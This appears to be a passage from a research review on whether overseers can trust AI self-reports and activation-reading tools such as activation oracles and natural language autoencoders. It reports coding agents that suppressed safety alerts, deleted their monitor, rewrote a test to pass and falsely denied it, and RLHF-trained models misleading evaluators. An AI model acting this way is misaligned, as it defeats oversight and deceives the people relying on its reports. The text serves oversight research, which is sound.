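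The oracle gave the same classification in 53 of the 54 cases, and it never correctly identified the missing fact. It also reported missing information for 59 per cent of the phrases from complete problems. Since its answers hardly changed between complete and incomplete problems, its warning must have been about equally common for both, which gives it a likelihood ratio of about 1.

In another test, the oracle had to explain why the target was about to change its approach to an arithmetic problem. About 10 per cent of its explanations were both correct and specific. After Jakkli and colleagues removed the cases that a language model could answer correctly from the preceding text, about 5 per cent remained, or roughly 100 of 2,300. In a smaller test, they edited the earlier reasoning so that the target changed course for a new reason. Whenever the oracle updated its answer correctly, it repeated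 a keyword from just before the words whose activations they had recorded.

### Text-only baselines

A text-only baseline is a model that answers the same questions as the oracle using the target's text but not its activations. If the baseline does as well as the oracle, the oracle's score is not evidence that the oracle read anything beyond the text.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) applied this baseline to two older methods: Latent Interpretation Tuning, from which activation oracles developed, and Patchscopes, which needs no training. The questions came from earlier evaluations of these methods. For instance, the target might read a phrase about the United States, and the describing model would have to name the country's currency.

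With Llama 3.1 8B as both target and describing model, the trained method answered 64 per cent of questions correctly, the same score the Llama model got when it saw only the text. With Ministral 8B, the text-only version scored 68 per cent and the trained method 61 per cent. Patchscopes did much worse with both models. Li and colleagues also trained a model to reconstruct the original text from the activations, then had an ordinary Llama model answer from the reconstruction. This approach did at least as well as the trained method on four of the six kinds of question. Much of the trained method's apparent success could therefore come from recovering the original text.

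In their strictest test, the researchers taught a target model biographies of invented people. Even the countries and foods were made up, so a describing model could learn them only from the target's activations. Both methods scored zero. The researchers then taught the biographies to the describing model but not to the target. Accuracy now ranged from 12 to 50 per cent, depending on the method and the question, because the describing model was reporting what it had been taught as if it came from the target.

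Activation oracles do somewhat better on a similar test. Karvonen and colleagues taught target models about 100 invented people whose foods, sports and countries were real, then gave them only a person's name. Oracles for the open models answered about 14 per cent of open-ended questions correctly, compared with 5 per cent for untrained copies, and an oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35 per cent. The oracles evidently read something that was not in the text, but only a small part of what the targets knew, since the targets could answer over 80 per cent of such questions.

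Jakkli and colleagues found signs of this too. The oracle correctly answered 66 per cent of 15 multiple-choice questions about why the target was changing course, compared with 47 per cent for a model given only the same few words. It was also much better than that baseline at recovering earlier words. In a third test, they pushed the target's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate. The oracle detected the shift, but a model that read the output did not, because the text had hardly changed. This result is the most useful for an overseer, though the test involved only one concept.

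A text-only baseline should see as much text as the overseer, who usually has the whole conversation. A baseline that sees only three words is too easy to beat. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) mention an early trial in which they trained a model on the same task as an oracle but gave it the full preceding text instead of activations. This model performed about as well as the oracle. They don't regard this as strong evidence, but note that if the result held on every task, oracles would be no more useful for monitoring than a model that reads the transcript. An oracle could still show whether a particular activation contains a piece of information.

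### Making the answers more specific

Bauer and colleagues, including Karvonen and Nanda, replied to the March results in June, arguing that some of the poor scores came from how researchers had measured the answers. On yes-or-no questions, oracles based on Qwen tended to answer "no" whatever the activations contained. On a test of whether the target was giving in to a user's opinion, one oracle's accuracy was 0.50, which is chance. But the probability it gave to "yes" was usually higher when the target was giving in, and this separated the two kinds of case with an AUC of 0.83. The one-word answers hid useful information, much as Qwen's stated confidence did in Ferrara's experiment.

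This explains only part of the disagreement. Jakkli and colleagues had also reported an AUC for a similar test, of 0.60. Both tests used the Scruples dataset, but Bauer's experiments used a smaller Qwen model, so the scores are not directly comparable. The reply also doesn't help an overseer who reads only the words very much, because someone would have to extract the probabilities and choose a threshold to use the hidden signal.

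Researchers also sometimes gave the oracle too few activations. When asked why the target was about to change course, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with one activation and 2.10 with the last 50. A model that read the full text scored lower than 2.10.

Bauer and colleagues also found a likely cause of the vagueness. Many questions in the original training data asked for details of a complicated prompt that the activations might not contain. An oracle trained on such questions can learn to guess or to stay general. For the new data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 split examples of a target's reasoning into an earlier and a later part and wrote a question about the later part. The question had to be hard to answer from the earlier text but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the target is about to reject a calculation, the oracle might have to predict which step the target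 will reject.

The researchers built AObench, a set of tests for activation oracles, to measure the results. The new data raised the overall score from 0.244 to 0.310, where chance is 0. The score rose to 0.435 with the addition of activations from several layers, training text written by the target model, and a stronger injection.

Higher "vagueness" and "hallucination" scores are better, despite their names. The vagueness score rose from 0.076 to 0.205, so answers became more specific, though the score is still low. The hallucination score rose from 68.8 to 84.6 per cent, which means fewer errors. It averages four tests, including whether the oracle notices missing information and whether it can predict a hidden number, so it isn't just the share of answers without false details.

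False details seem to have become more common when the researchers first introduced the new questions. Bauer and colleagues attribute this to the oracle's more specific claims, which gave a grader more to mark as false. In one of Jakkli's examples, a model has worked out how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan and is about to reconsider whether the frying time was three or four minutes. An oracle could answer that the model is rechecking an assumption, which is true almost whenever a model reconsiders. An answer that mentions the frying time is more likely to be wrong, but it would help an overseer see where to look. A test that counted only false details would favour the vaguer answer, so researchers need to score specificity as well.

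### Asking ten times

Repeated sampling is an easy way to remove many false details. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times per item and kept an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. This filter raised the share of correct answers from 46.6 to 94.3 per cent, but it kept answers for only 19.4 per cent of the items.

Out of 1,000 items, the oracle would name the right word in about 466. The filter would keep 194 answers, of which about 183 would be right and 11 wrong. It would remove over 500 wrong answers, but also about 280 right ones. That works well for an investigator looking for a few reliable leads, but poorly for a monitor that must not miss anything.

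A secret word also makes agreement unusually easy to check, because two answers either match or don't. With longer answers, filtering by agreement may favour vague ones. Ten attempts could easily match in describing the model as "thinking about the problem" but differ on which step it doubts. Agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle to predict the answers to arithmetic problems, it kept returning 10 and 12, whether the true answer was 138 or −8369. A consensus filter could pass a systematic error like this.

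### Natural language autoencoders

An activation oracle needs a question, which can suggest an answer, but a natural language autoencoder describes an activation without being asked anything. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built it from two modified copies of the target model. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single activation in place of a word and writes four or five short passages about it. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to reproduce the activation from those passages alone. The verbalizer is rewarded when the reconstruction is close to the original.

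The researchers report how well the round trip works as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared distance from the mean activation)

A reconstructor that returned the mean activation for every text would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1. The autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

This goal doesn't require the descriptions to be readable English, let alone true. In early experiments, they sometimes degenerated into nonsense while the reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first trained both parts on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 had written of the text before each activation, and then penalised the verbalizer for drifting too far from that style. The summaries were Claude's guesses at what a language model would be "thinking" at that point, so the descriptions'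 fluent, explanatory tone comes from another model.

The developers nevertheless have substantial evidence that the descriptions are useful. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The language appeared in the descriptions well before the model used it, and in one case before the prompt contained any obvious clue. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but not the response.

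The researchers also edited the descriptions to change Opus's behaviour. Opus had to complete a rhyme after "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, changed related words to match, and used the reconstructor to turn both versions into activations. When they added the difference between them to Opus's activation, Opus stopped using "rabbit" and ended the rhyme with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

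The researchers also looked for signs that Opus suspected a test without saying so. They sampled 50 words from each response and counted a transcript as showing suspicion if any of the descriptions mentioned a test. This happened in 4 per cent of ordinary coding conversations. The rate exceeded 5 per cent on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those the model never voiced suspicion. More realistic versions of the prompts lowered the rate or left it unchanged. In one evaluation, however, the method found less suspicion than the model had openly expressed, so a low rate doesn't show that a model suspected nothing.

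Finally, the developers gave an autoencoder to AI agents that were auditing a deliberately misaligned model. The model had learned from documents about a fictitious research paper which answers its reward system favoured, and was secretly exploiting this. Agents with the autoencoder could find the cause without searching the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights already contained the same information. Li and colleagues' results make it hard to tell how much of its output came from the activations and how much from those weights. The source may not matter to an auditor if the lead is correct.

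Later work suggests that how well the method works depends on the task. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied it to the difference between an altered model and its original. The method recovered the secret word for most of the models trained to hide one, but did not match the best existing methods at detecting broader misalignment.

### True themes and false details

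Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the descriptions' claims about the text the target had read. Claims about its theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, the description of a passage about Korean historical records was right about the subject but included a source, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved.

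They therefore advise users to read for themes and to give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring words, which were more likely to be true. Users who follow this advice are less likely to believe something false, but they focus on the least informative parts of the descriptions. A mention of Korean history may be correct at every word of the passage, but anyone who has the passage can already see that it is about Korean history. The theme was more informative in the language-switching case because the prompt was in English and gave little reason to expect Russian.

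Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, try to reduce false details by first reconstructing the source text from an activation (text inversion), then having another model answer questions about the reconstruction. An overseer can inspect the reconstruction, which makes it easier to see where an answer came from. Compared with the best earlier method, the system improved recovery of the general meaning by up to 17.1 percentage points and of details by up to 9.3. However, it mainly recovers the target model's input, not what the model did with it.

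### Identifying a state and explaining it

Šekrst and Geld argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a good reconstruction doesn't show that a description explains anything. They imagine a description stating that an activation occurs with words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to identify the activation from the mention of those words alone. The reconstruction score would then be the same whether the claim about softening bad news was true, false or missing.

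The developers had tested something close to this by deleting individual claims. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims related to the text harmed it more than deleting unrelated ones. Šekrst and Geld infer that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the subject, and that true claims tend to be closest, so the first pattern may not show that the score depends on truth. The developers describe both patterns as noisy and call the reconstructor only a weak check on single claims.

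Two other studies tested this weakness on a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) changed 1,517 specific claims in the autoencoder's descriptions to false alternatives, one at a time, and measured whether the reconstruction got worse. It got noticeably worse for only about 2 per cent of the claims, although the descriptions as a whole reconstructed well. Paraphrasing a description did little harm, whereas hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction, so the reconstruction evidently depended mostly on the description's general meaning. The 2 per cent is a lower bound, because in a related check the method detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28 per cent of the time. If the main test missed real effects at the same rate, the corrected figure would still be only about 7 per cent.

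In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) used the reconstructor to turn competing descriptions into activations, then chose the description whose activation was closest to the real one. The correct description was chosen over descriptions of other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative differed from the original in a single claim, such as "copyright" in place of "trademark", the original was chosen only 60.2 per cent of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, the 95 per cent interval runs from about 47 to 73 per cent, which includes the 50 per cent expected by chance.

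This test was easier than a human overseer's task, because the reconstructor could compare each description with the real activation, which an overseer can't do. But it may also have been too harsh, because Denamganaï assumed that the autoencoder's original description was true. Such descriptions often contain false details, so some of the altered claims may have been wrong to begin with, and a perfect judge would then have had no reason to prefer the original.

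Both studies support the argument about the score, at least for one fairly small model. But they tested claims about the text, while Šekrst and Geld are most concerned with claims about what a state does, which no transcript can settle. The argument shows that a high reconstruction score is no reason to believe such claims, but it doesn't show that they are usually false.

A better test is whether editing the explanation changes the target's behaviour. In another of the developers' experiments, Opus's instructions contained a rule that rewarded even numbers, and a user then asked for an odd one. Opus almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The developers edited the description so that even numbers were "penalised" instead of "rewarded", and added the resulting difference to Opus's activations. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, while a random change to its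 activations had less effect. If the description had been irrelevant to the choice, the edit should have had no more effect than the random change.

Šekrst and Geld accept that this links the state to the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. Adding the difference might work like adding a sentence to the prompt, and so affect the answer whatever the original state was. They raise a similar objection to the experiment on suspicion of tests, where the state might represent artificial wording rather than a belief that someone is testing the model. They still recommend this kind of editing for checking individual claims. If changing a claim doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that claim. If it does, researchers can add the difference to the target model's activations and see whether the model behaves as the claim implies.

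## How training shapes what models say about themselves

Activation oracles learned to give general answers partly because their training included questions about details they couldn't determine. Ordinary training could also teach a model to describe its own work in general terms, depending on how raters score those descriptions.

Suppose a rater gives 1 point for a correct specific claim, −1 for a wrong one and 0.5 for a vague one. A specific claim with probability p of being right earns 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than 0.5 only if p is above 0.75. Say a model is 60 per cent sure that an expired password stopped last night's transfer of customer records. Naming the expired password as the cause would earn 0.2 points on average, while "Several factors may have affected the transfer" would earn 0.5. Training on these scores would favour the vague answer, although the specific one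 would show an overseer where to look.

This assumes that the rater catches every wrong claim. If the rater catches only a share c of them and gives the rest full marks, a specific claim scores 1 − 2c(1 − p) on average, which beats the vague claim when c(1 − p) is below 0.25. With a rater who catches half of the errors, a specific claim scores higher than the vague one if it is more than 50 per cent likely to be right. With a rater who catches fewer than a quarter, it scores higher even if the model has no chance of being right. Under the same scoring, less careful checking can therefore shift the reward from vagueness to convincing falsehoods.

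### Training on human approval

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare some of a model's outputs, and a second model learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to produce outputs with high predicted ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on whether this training makes wrong answers more convincing.

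In one task, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, a model wrote a program for a coding problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

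The researchers tried two rewards for the reading task, one learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and one from public votes on chatbot answers. They had too few human ratings for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward imitated their evaluators, who mostly wrote a few simple tests.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
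|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, votes on chatbots | +9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of correct outputs hardly rose. The acceptance rates for wrong outputs cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. When the researchers rewarded actual correctness instead, the models improved and their wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem. Under the invented scores above, evaluators who accepted every correct claim and 65 per cent of wrong ones would reward a specific claim that was only about 30 per cent likely to be right.

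The wrong answers don't seem to have become vaguer. Before training, the arguments for them often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. Afterwards, they were more consistent and their invented evidence was more believable. One argument about open-access journals claimed a gain of $16 billion a year for the American economy, and the evaluator agreed with the answer because of the statistics. The programs did become harder to check, because they had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Evaluators therefore relied on their own tests, which wrong programs often passed.

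In the reading task, the model offered its arguments as reasons for its choice, so they were explanations. But they were about a passage rather than the model's own conduct, and nobody measured how vague they were.

### Empty rhetoric and weasel words

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) counts vague wording. It takes the term "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used it for speech produced without regard for its truth. Two of the paper's four categories concern vagueness. Empty rhetoric is fluent text without substance, such as praise for a car's "style, charm, and adventure". Weasel words are qualifiers that avoid a firm statement, as in "Studies suggest our product may help improve results in some cases." The other two categories are unverified claims and paltering, which means using true statements to mislead.

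They also defined a Bullshit Index:

index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between the model's belief that a statement is true and what it tells the user. The researchers measured the belief as the probability the model gave to "true" in a multiple-choice question, and coded the claim as 1 for true and 0 for false. The index is near 0 if the model's claims closely follow its beliefs, or if it systematically says the opposite of what it believes. It is 1 if claims and beliefs are unrelated. The index can't measure vagueness because it compares the belief with a definite claim.

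The main tests used a simulated shop, in which an assistant might know a product's features but the user saw only the price. RLHF raised the index by 0.285, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.216 to 0.355. When the assistant did not know whether a product had the feature that mattered most to the user, it claimed the product did in 20.9 per cent of cases before RLHF and 84.5 per cent afterwards. It left the question open in 62.3 per cent of cases before and 9.7 per cent afterwards.

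The surrounding text still became emptier. Liang and colleagues report that empty rhetoric rose by 39.8 per cent and weasel words by 26.8 per cent (apparently percentage points), while more than 80 per cent of responses now got the top satisfaction rating. On a broader set of 2,400 scenarios, empty rhetoric and weasel words each rose by less than 10 per cent. In the shop, neither significantly affected the quality of evaluators' purchases after training, whereas paltering made the purchases much worse.

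A language model assigned the categories, and it matched the majority of human judges 70 to 90 per cent of the time. But the judges' agreement with one another was only 0.03 to 0.18, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The counts of vague wording are therefore less reliable than the figures for false claims, which the researchers could check against a table of product features.

Liang's team tested sales talk and advice, not self-reports, so neither experiment shows that training on raters' approval also rewards vague accounts of a model's own work. It is reasonable to suspect that it does, because raters usually know even less about that work than a shopper knows about a television.

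### Rewarding confessions

Developers can also reward a model's account separately from the work it describes. *Split Personality Training* (2026) describes how Joglekar and colleagues at OpenAI did this in 2025. Their models wrote a confession after the main answer and were rewarded for its honesty regardless of how well they had done the task, so admitting a shortcut did not lower their reward for the task. The models left little of their misbehaviour out of the confessions.

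A low miss rate means little without a low rate of false confessions, as the small Qwen model's blanket admissions about hints showed. *Did you lie?* (2026) measured false confessions by asking models about traits they had not been trained to have. For each of four traits, including self-promotion and inventing citations, Llama-3.3-70B confessed on 7 or 8 of 40 questions, while two Qwen models confessed on at most one. If a model with the trait confessed 80 per cent of the time, a confession would be about 4 times as likely from a model with the trait as from one without it, given a false-confession rate of about 20 per cent, as with Llama. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, or one question in 40, it would be 32 times as likely. However, some of Llama's confessions may have been true, because language models sometimes invent citations without being trained to.

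False confessions can be detailed. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) trained student models on the outputs of teachers with hidden quirks, then asked the students to confess. Confession rates varied greatly with the quirk and the wording of the question. A control student, whose teacher was benign, also confessed to specific, sinister-sounding goals that matched none of the implanted quirks. These goals shared a generic theme of maximising engagement and data, and most of their details came from the question. An overseer who asked only one question could easily have mistaken such a confession for evidence of a real hidden goal.

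Training a model to admit small errors can make it more likely to admit larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained models to make factual errors and then admit them. The models became more likely to admit the details of hidden objectives in sabotage tasks, even when their prompts pressured them to conceal those details.

Both methods train the weights that the model uses for its ordinary work, so they could in theory make that work worse. *Split Personality Training* avoids this by training honest reporting into an adapter, a small set of extra weights that stays off while the model does its task. *Introspection Adapters* also trains an adapter, using many models with known behaviours, such as answering mathematics questions correctly only when given a password. Some training examples pair the true description of a model with descriptions of unrelated behaviours.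 In principle, this discourages answers that would fit any of the models equally well.

### Rewarding answers that an experiment can check

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (Li, Guo et al., 2025) trained models to answer questions that experiments had already settled. The questions were what kind of text activates a particular direction inside the model, what would happen if researchers replaced some of the activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of", and whether removing a hint from an exam question would change the model's answer.

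For the last two, the model had to predict whether the output would change and, if so, to what. A reply such as "the hint may have played some role" would score nothing. The researchers also balanced the examples so that always predicting "no change" would be right only about half the time.

| Who predicted Qwen3-8B's output | Fully correct, activations replaced | Fully correct, hint removed |
|---|---|---|
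| Qwen3-8B before training | 5.0% | 8.9% |
| Qwen3-8B after training | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after the same training | 54.1% | 58.1% |

Before training, Qwen predicted a change in only 8.6 per cent of the hint cases. Training on tens of thousands of examples was enough to make its predictions useful, at least for this kind of question.

Qwen's lead over Llama is evidence of privileged access, but other results complicate it. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77 out of 100 at describing directions inside that model, while the model itself scored 76. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64, or 74 when the researchers first aligned its activations with the smaller model's. For this task, similar internals seem to matter more than being the same model. As described earlier, Karvonen's team found no advantage for self-prediction on a wider range of behaviours.

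The trained copy also explains the original model rather than itself, so it has the same weakness as self-reports trained on a behavioural record. Li and colleagues warn that more faithful explanations could encourage overseers to rely on them too much, and they want more rigorous methods for confirming explanations whenever the stakes are high.

Karvonen and colleagues (2026) applied similar training to unexpected behaviour in real conversations. Models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether a given edit to the prompt would have changed what they did. This ability carried over to new kinds of prompt, and the trained models came within 0.03 AUC of Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. They did not clearly beat it, so an overseer could have got much the same answers from another model.

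Training on free-text explanations worked less well than training on yes-or-no answers. The large Qwen model's accuracy at saying whether a hint had determined its answer rose from 59 to 68 per cent, but the small model's did not improve. The training targets may explain the difference. Each yes-or-no answer came from a measured outcome, whereas the free-text examples came from the investigating model, whose explanations the researchers call "often compelling" but probably wrong in part. A model that imitates these examples may learn how a good explanation sounds as well as what it should contain.

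*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a stricter reward for free-text explanations. The model earns it by mentioning the factors that changed its answer and leaving out those that did not, so citing every hint as a factor would not earn the reward.

### A reward that produced "be safe"

The most direct evidence that training can reward vague self-reports comes from *Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by two members of Li's team and others. They asked Llama-3.1-8B how it handles a certain type of request, separately gave it a real request of that type, and rewarded it when the two outputs agreed. With only this reward, models often reported the principle "be safe" for every situation. That might have been accurate by the model's own idea of safety, but it was useless for predicting when the model would refuse.

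To prevent this, the researchers changed the question so that the model had to name what it would refuse, what it would write and under what conditions. They also had eight judges with conflicting ethical frameworks decide whether the response complied with the rule. A utilitarian and a Kantian should disagree when the rule is as vague as "I aim to be a good and respectful model", but should reach the same verdict when it is precise.

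To test the new rules, the researchers had Google's Gemini write requests that Llama should refuse according to its own description. Llama refused 36 per cent of them before training and 92 per cent afterwards. On 400 borderline requests, the original rules had made Gemini's predictions slightly worse, with a normalized simulatability gain of −0.09. The new rules removed most of its errors and raised the gain to 0.81.

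The printed examples suggest that the model achieved this by stating precise rules that hardly address the subject of the question. When asked about requests that concern human control over AI, the trained Llama said it would refuse to give instructions for hacking credit cards or descriptions of suicide methods. When asked about hate speech, it said it would refuse to give suicide instructions or recipes for explosives. Most other models would refuse the same things. These rules may also have made the first test easier, since Gemini could satisfy it by asking for something extreme. No test swapped in another model's rules, so it is unclear how much of the gain was specific to Llama.

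The narrow rules still described Llama's behavior more accurately than the old ones. One user asked for a policy that would give an AI assistant final say over a company's projects, and Llama wrote it both before and after this training. An overseer who read the new rule would at least not have expected a refusal.

The training brought similar gains in Qwen3-8B, but that model complied with most requests by default, so the data contained too few refusals to test its rules properly. A vague rule could score as well as a specific one. This kind of training needs enough examples of both compliance and refusal.

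Pres and colleagues also made the self-report true by changing the behaviour to match it. This reduced successful attacks on a standard safety test from 15 to 0.5 per cent, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 1 to 10 per cent. The rules stayed vague and still made Gemini's predictions worse (−0.29).

### Agents' accounts in incident reports

Developers also depend on agents' reports in everyday work. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents weakened the systems that monitor them. *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) describes what the agents told their users.

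In the first case, a researcher asked an agent to build evaluation tasks from staff feedback on Slack, and told it not to post anything there while searching. When the monitor stalled, the agent eventually took this instruction as a reason to suppress safety alerts, and a subagent emptied their recipient lists. The agent then told the researcher only that it had sent no messages. This was specific and apparently true, but it left out the most important fact, that the alerts had been suppressed. The evidence was in the emptied lists and in the findings the monitor had kept recording.

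In the second case, an agent removed the monitor from a program it was migrating and replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required that there be none. It reported that the work was done and did not mention the monitor. When the user asked whether it had removed the monitor, it said no. The changed code showed that it had, and ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) quotes OpenAI's finding that the agent "falsely claimed" otherwise.

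Neither account was vague. In the second case, the agent answered a direct question with a claim that anyone with the code could refute, but the researcher in the first case had no obvious reason to ask about alerts. OpenAI published these cases because something had gone wrong, so they can't show how often agents' accounts mislead people. The company says it has no satisfying explanation for the behaviour and plans to look for one by comparing paired test scenarios, rerunning the agents from the same point and examining their activations. None of these methods relies on the agents' own accounts.

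A transcript sometimes shows what a model did but not why. In one case study from the work on natural language autoencoders, a model gave the right answer to a calculation and ignored a calculator's wrong output without saying so. The transcript shows the mismatch, but the proposed reason, that the model had already worked out the answer and trusted its own result, came from reading its activations.

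Anthropic has used such tools in system cards, the safety assessments it publishes with new models. According to Karvonen and colleagues, in the cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos 5 Anthropic applied them to questions with no known answer, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so, and mostly hedged about how far to trust the results. Karvonen's team tried three of these tools on questions whose answers they had measured. An agent that used the tools predicted the effects of edits to the prompt no better than one that only read the transcript. The tools' descriptions almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the feature that caused it. But for edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's output explicitly linked the two as cause and effect only 0.6 per cent of the time.

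## Evaluation designs that a vague answer cannot pass

An oversight team can test a model's self-reports by comparing them with a record of what the model did. But a good match doesn't show that a report is about that model, because a description of AI models in general may match the record too.

### Accuracy about models in general and about one model

Psychologists faced the same problem in the 1950s, when they tried to measure how well people understand one another. In a typical study, a judge predicted another person's answers to a questionnaire, and the researchers treated agreement with the real answers as a measure of empathy or diagnostic skill. In *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"* (1954, published as a journal article in 1955), Cronbach used algebra to show that this score mixes several abilities. These include stereotype accuracy, which is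 knowing how people in general answer each question, and differential accuracy, which is knowing how one person's answers differ from everyone else's.

A judge can be good at predicting a group's average answers but bad at predicting how its members differ. Cronbach illustrated this with eight job candidates who had interviewed one another. Their predictions of the group's average answer to each question had a mean correlation of 0.74 with the real averages, but the correlations for their predictions of differences between individuals were generally low.

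The same can happen with a model's self-report. The following rates of misconduct are invented.

| | Situation A | Situation B | Situation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of other models | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| This model's true rate | 30% | 40% | 50% |
| This model's report | 10% | 40% | 70% |
| A more distinctive report | 25% | 40% | 55% |

The model's report has a perfect correlation of 1 with its behaviour because both rise in equal steps from A to C. But the report only repeats the average and contains nothing specific to this model. An overseer who believed it would expect little trouble in situation A, where this model misbehaves three times as often as the others.

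The more distinctive report also has a correlation of 1, so telling the two reports apart requires subtracting the average. The model's behaviour differs from the average by +20, 0 and −20 points. Its own report matches the average in all three cases, while the distinctive report differs by +15, 0 and −15. The average has to leave out the model under test, or that model's behaviour will affect the baseline.

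Cronbach also showed that a judge who knows something real about individuals can still predict them worse than a judge who treats everyone alike. Suppose models' true rates in one situation have a standard deviation of 20 points, and their self-reported rates are equally spread out and correlate with the true rates at 0.4. An overseer who predicts the average for every model will have a root mean square error of 20 points. One who believes every report will have an error of 21.9, because the reports exaggerate the differences between models more than they reveal them. If the overseer moves only 40 per cent of the way from the average towards each report, the error falls to 18.3. A team should therefore find out how far to trust a model's claims to differ from the average before acting on them.

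### The matching test

A matching test measures whether people can tell which model wrote which report. Six models each write a self-report. Evaluators remove the names, shuffle the reports and ask a judge to match them to six behaviour records, one for each model. If all six reports are much the same, the judge can only guess.

There are 720 ways to pair six reports with six records, and a judge who guesses will get one pair right on average.

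| Correct pairs | Ways | Probability by guessing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 265 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 264 | 36.7% |
| 2 | 135 | 18.8% |
| 3 | 40 | 5.6% |
| 4 | 15 | 2.1% |
| 6 | 1 | 0.1% |

A judge cannot get exactly five of the six pairs right, because the sixth pair follows from the other five. A judge who guesses at random gets four or more right about 2 per cent of the time, so a judge who scores that well has probably used information in the reports.

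One set of six is a weak test, though. Guessing gets one pair right on average, but it gets three or more right 8 per cent of the time. With ten different sets, guessing gets 10 of the 60 pairs right on average, and 17 or more only about 3 per cent of the time. Adding judges to the same set helps less, because they may all fall for the same misleading clue. To allow for this, the team can add up the judges' correct pairs under each of the 720 possible answer keys. The result is convincing only if the true key has one of the highest totals.

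Judges can also succeed for the wrong reason. Blandfort and Pawar cite work by Sun and colleagues in which classifiers identified with high accuracy which model had written a text. A judge could similarly pair a wordy report with a record full of wordy transcripts. The records should therefore consist of rates rather than transcripts, and another model should rewrite all the reports in one style. Someone then has to check that the rewriting hasn't removed or added any claims.

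### A precedent from astrology

Researchers have used matching tests on astrologers for decades. The best known is *Double-Blind Test of Astrology* (Carlson, 1983), published in *Nature* as *A double-blind test of astrology* (1985). Carlson gave astrologers a person's natal chart, which maps the sky at the time and place of birth, and three profiles from the California Personality Inventory, a 480-question test. One profile belonged to that person and the other two to other volunteers. Astrologers helped design the experiment and predicted that they would choose the right profile at least half the time.

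Neither Carlson nor the astrologers knew which code number belonged to which volunteer. Carlson also fixed the methods of analysis before looking at the data, and required a result to differ from a prediction by at least 2.5 standard deviations to count against it. Across 116 charts, the astrologers chose the right profile 34 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected by chance and the 50 per cent they had predicted. They were no more likely to be right when they rated the fit highly.

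The other half of the experiment is more useful to an oversight team, although Carlson drew no conclusion from it. Eighty-three volunteers each read three descriptions written by astrologers and tried to pick the one based on their own chart. Only 34 per cent succeeded, about the rate expected from guessing. But the volunteers couldn't reliably recognise their own personality-test profiles either. Of 56 people, 45 per cent chose correctly, compared with 42 per cent of a control group who saw the same sets of profiles, none of them their own. If people can't recognise their own profile from an established test, their failure to recognise an astrologer's description isn't evidence against the astrologer.

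A matching test therefore needs a positive control, meaning a description that judges ought to be able to match. In *Science versus the stars* (2008), 52 students chose between a true and a bogus summary of themselves. They picked the true one more often than chance when the summaries came from an established personality test, which served as the positive control, but not when they came from astrology. When the students rated accuracy instead, both kinds of summary produced a Barnum effect, so accuracy ratings alone could easily have missed the difference.

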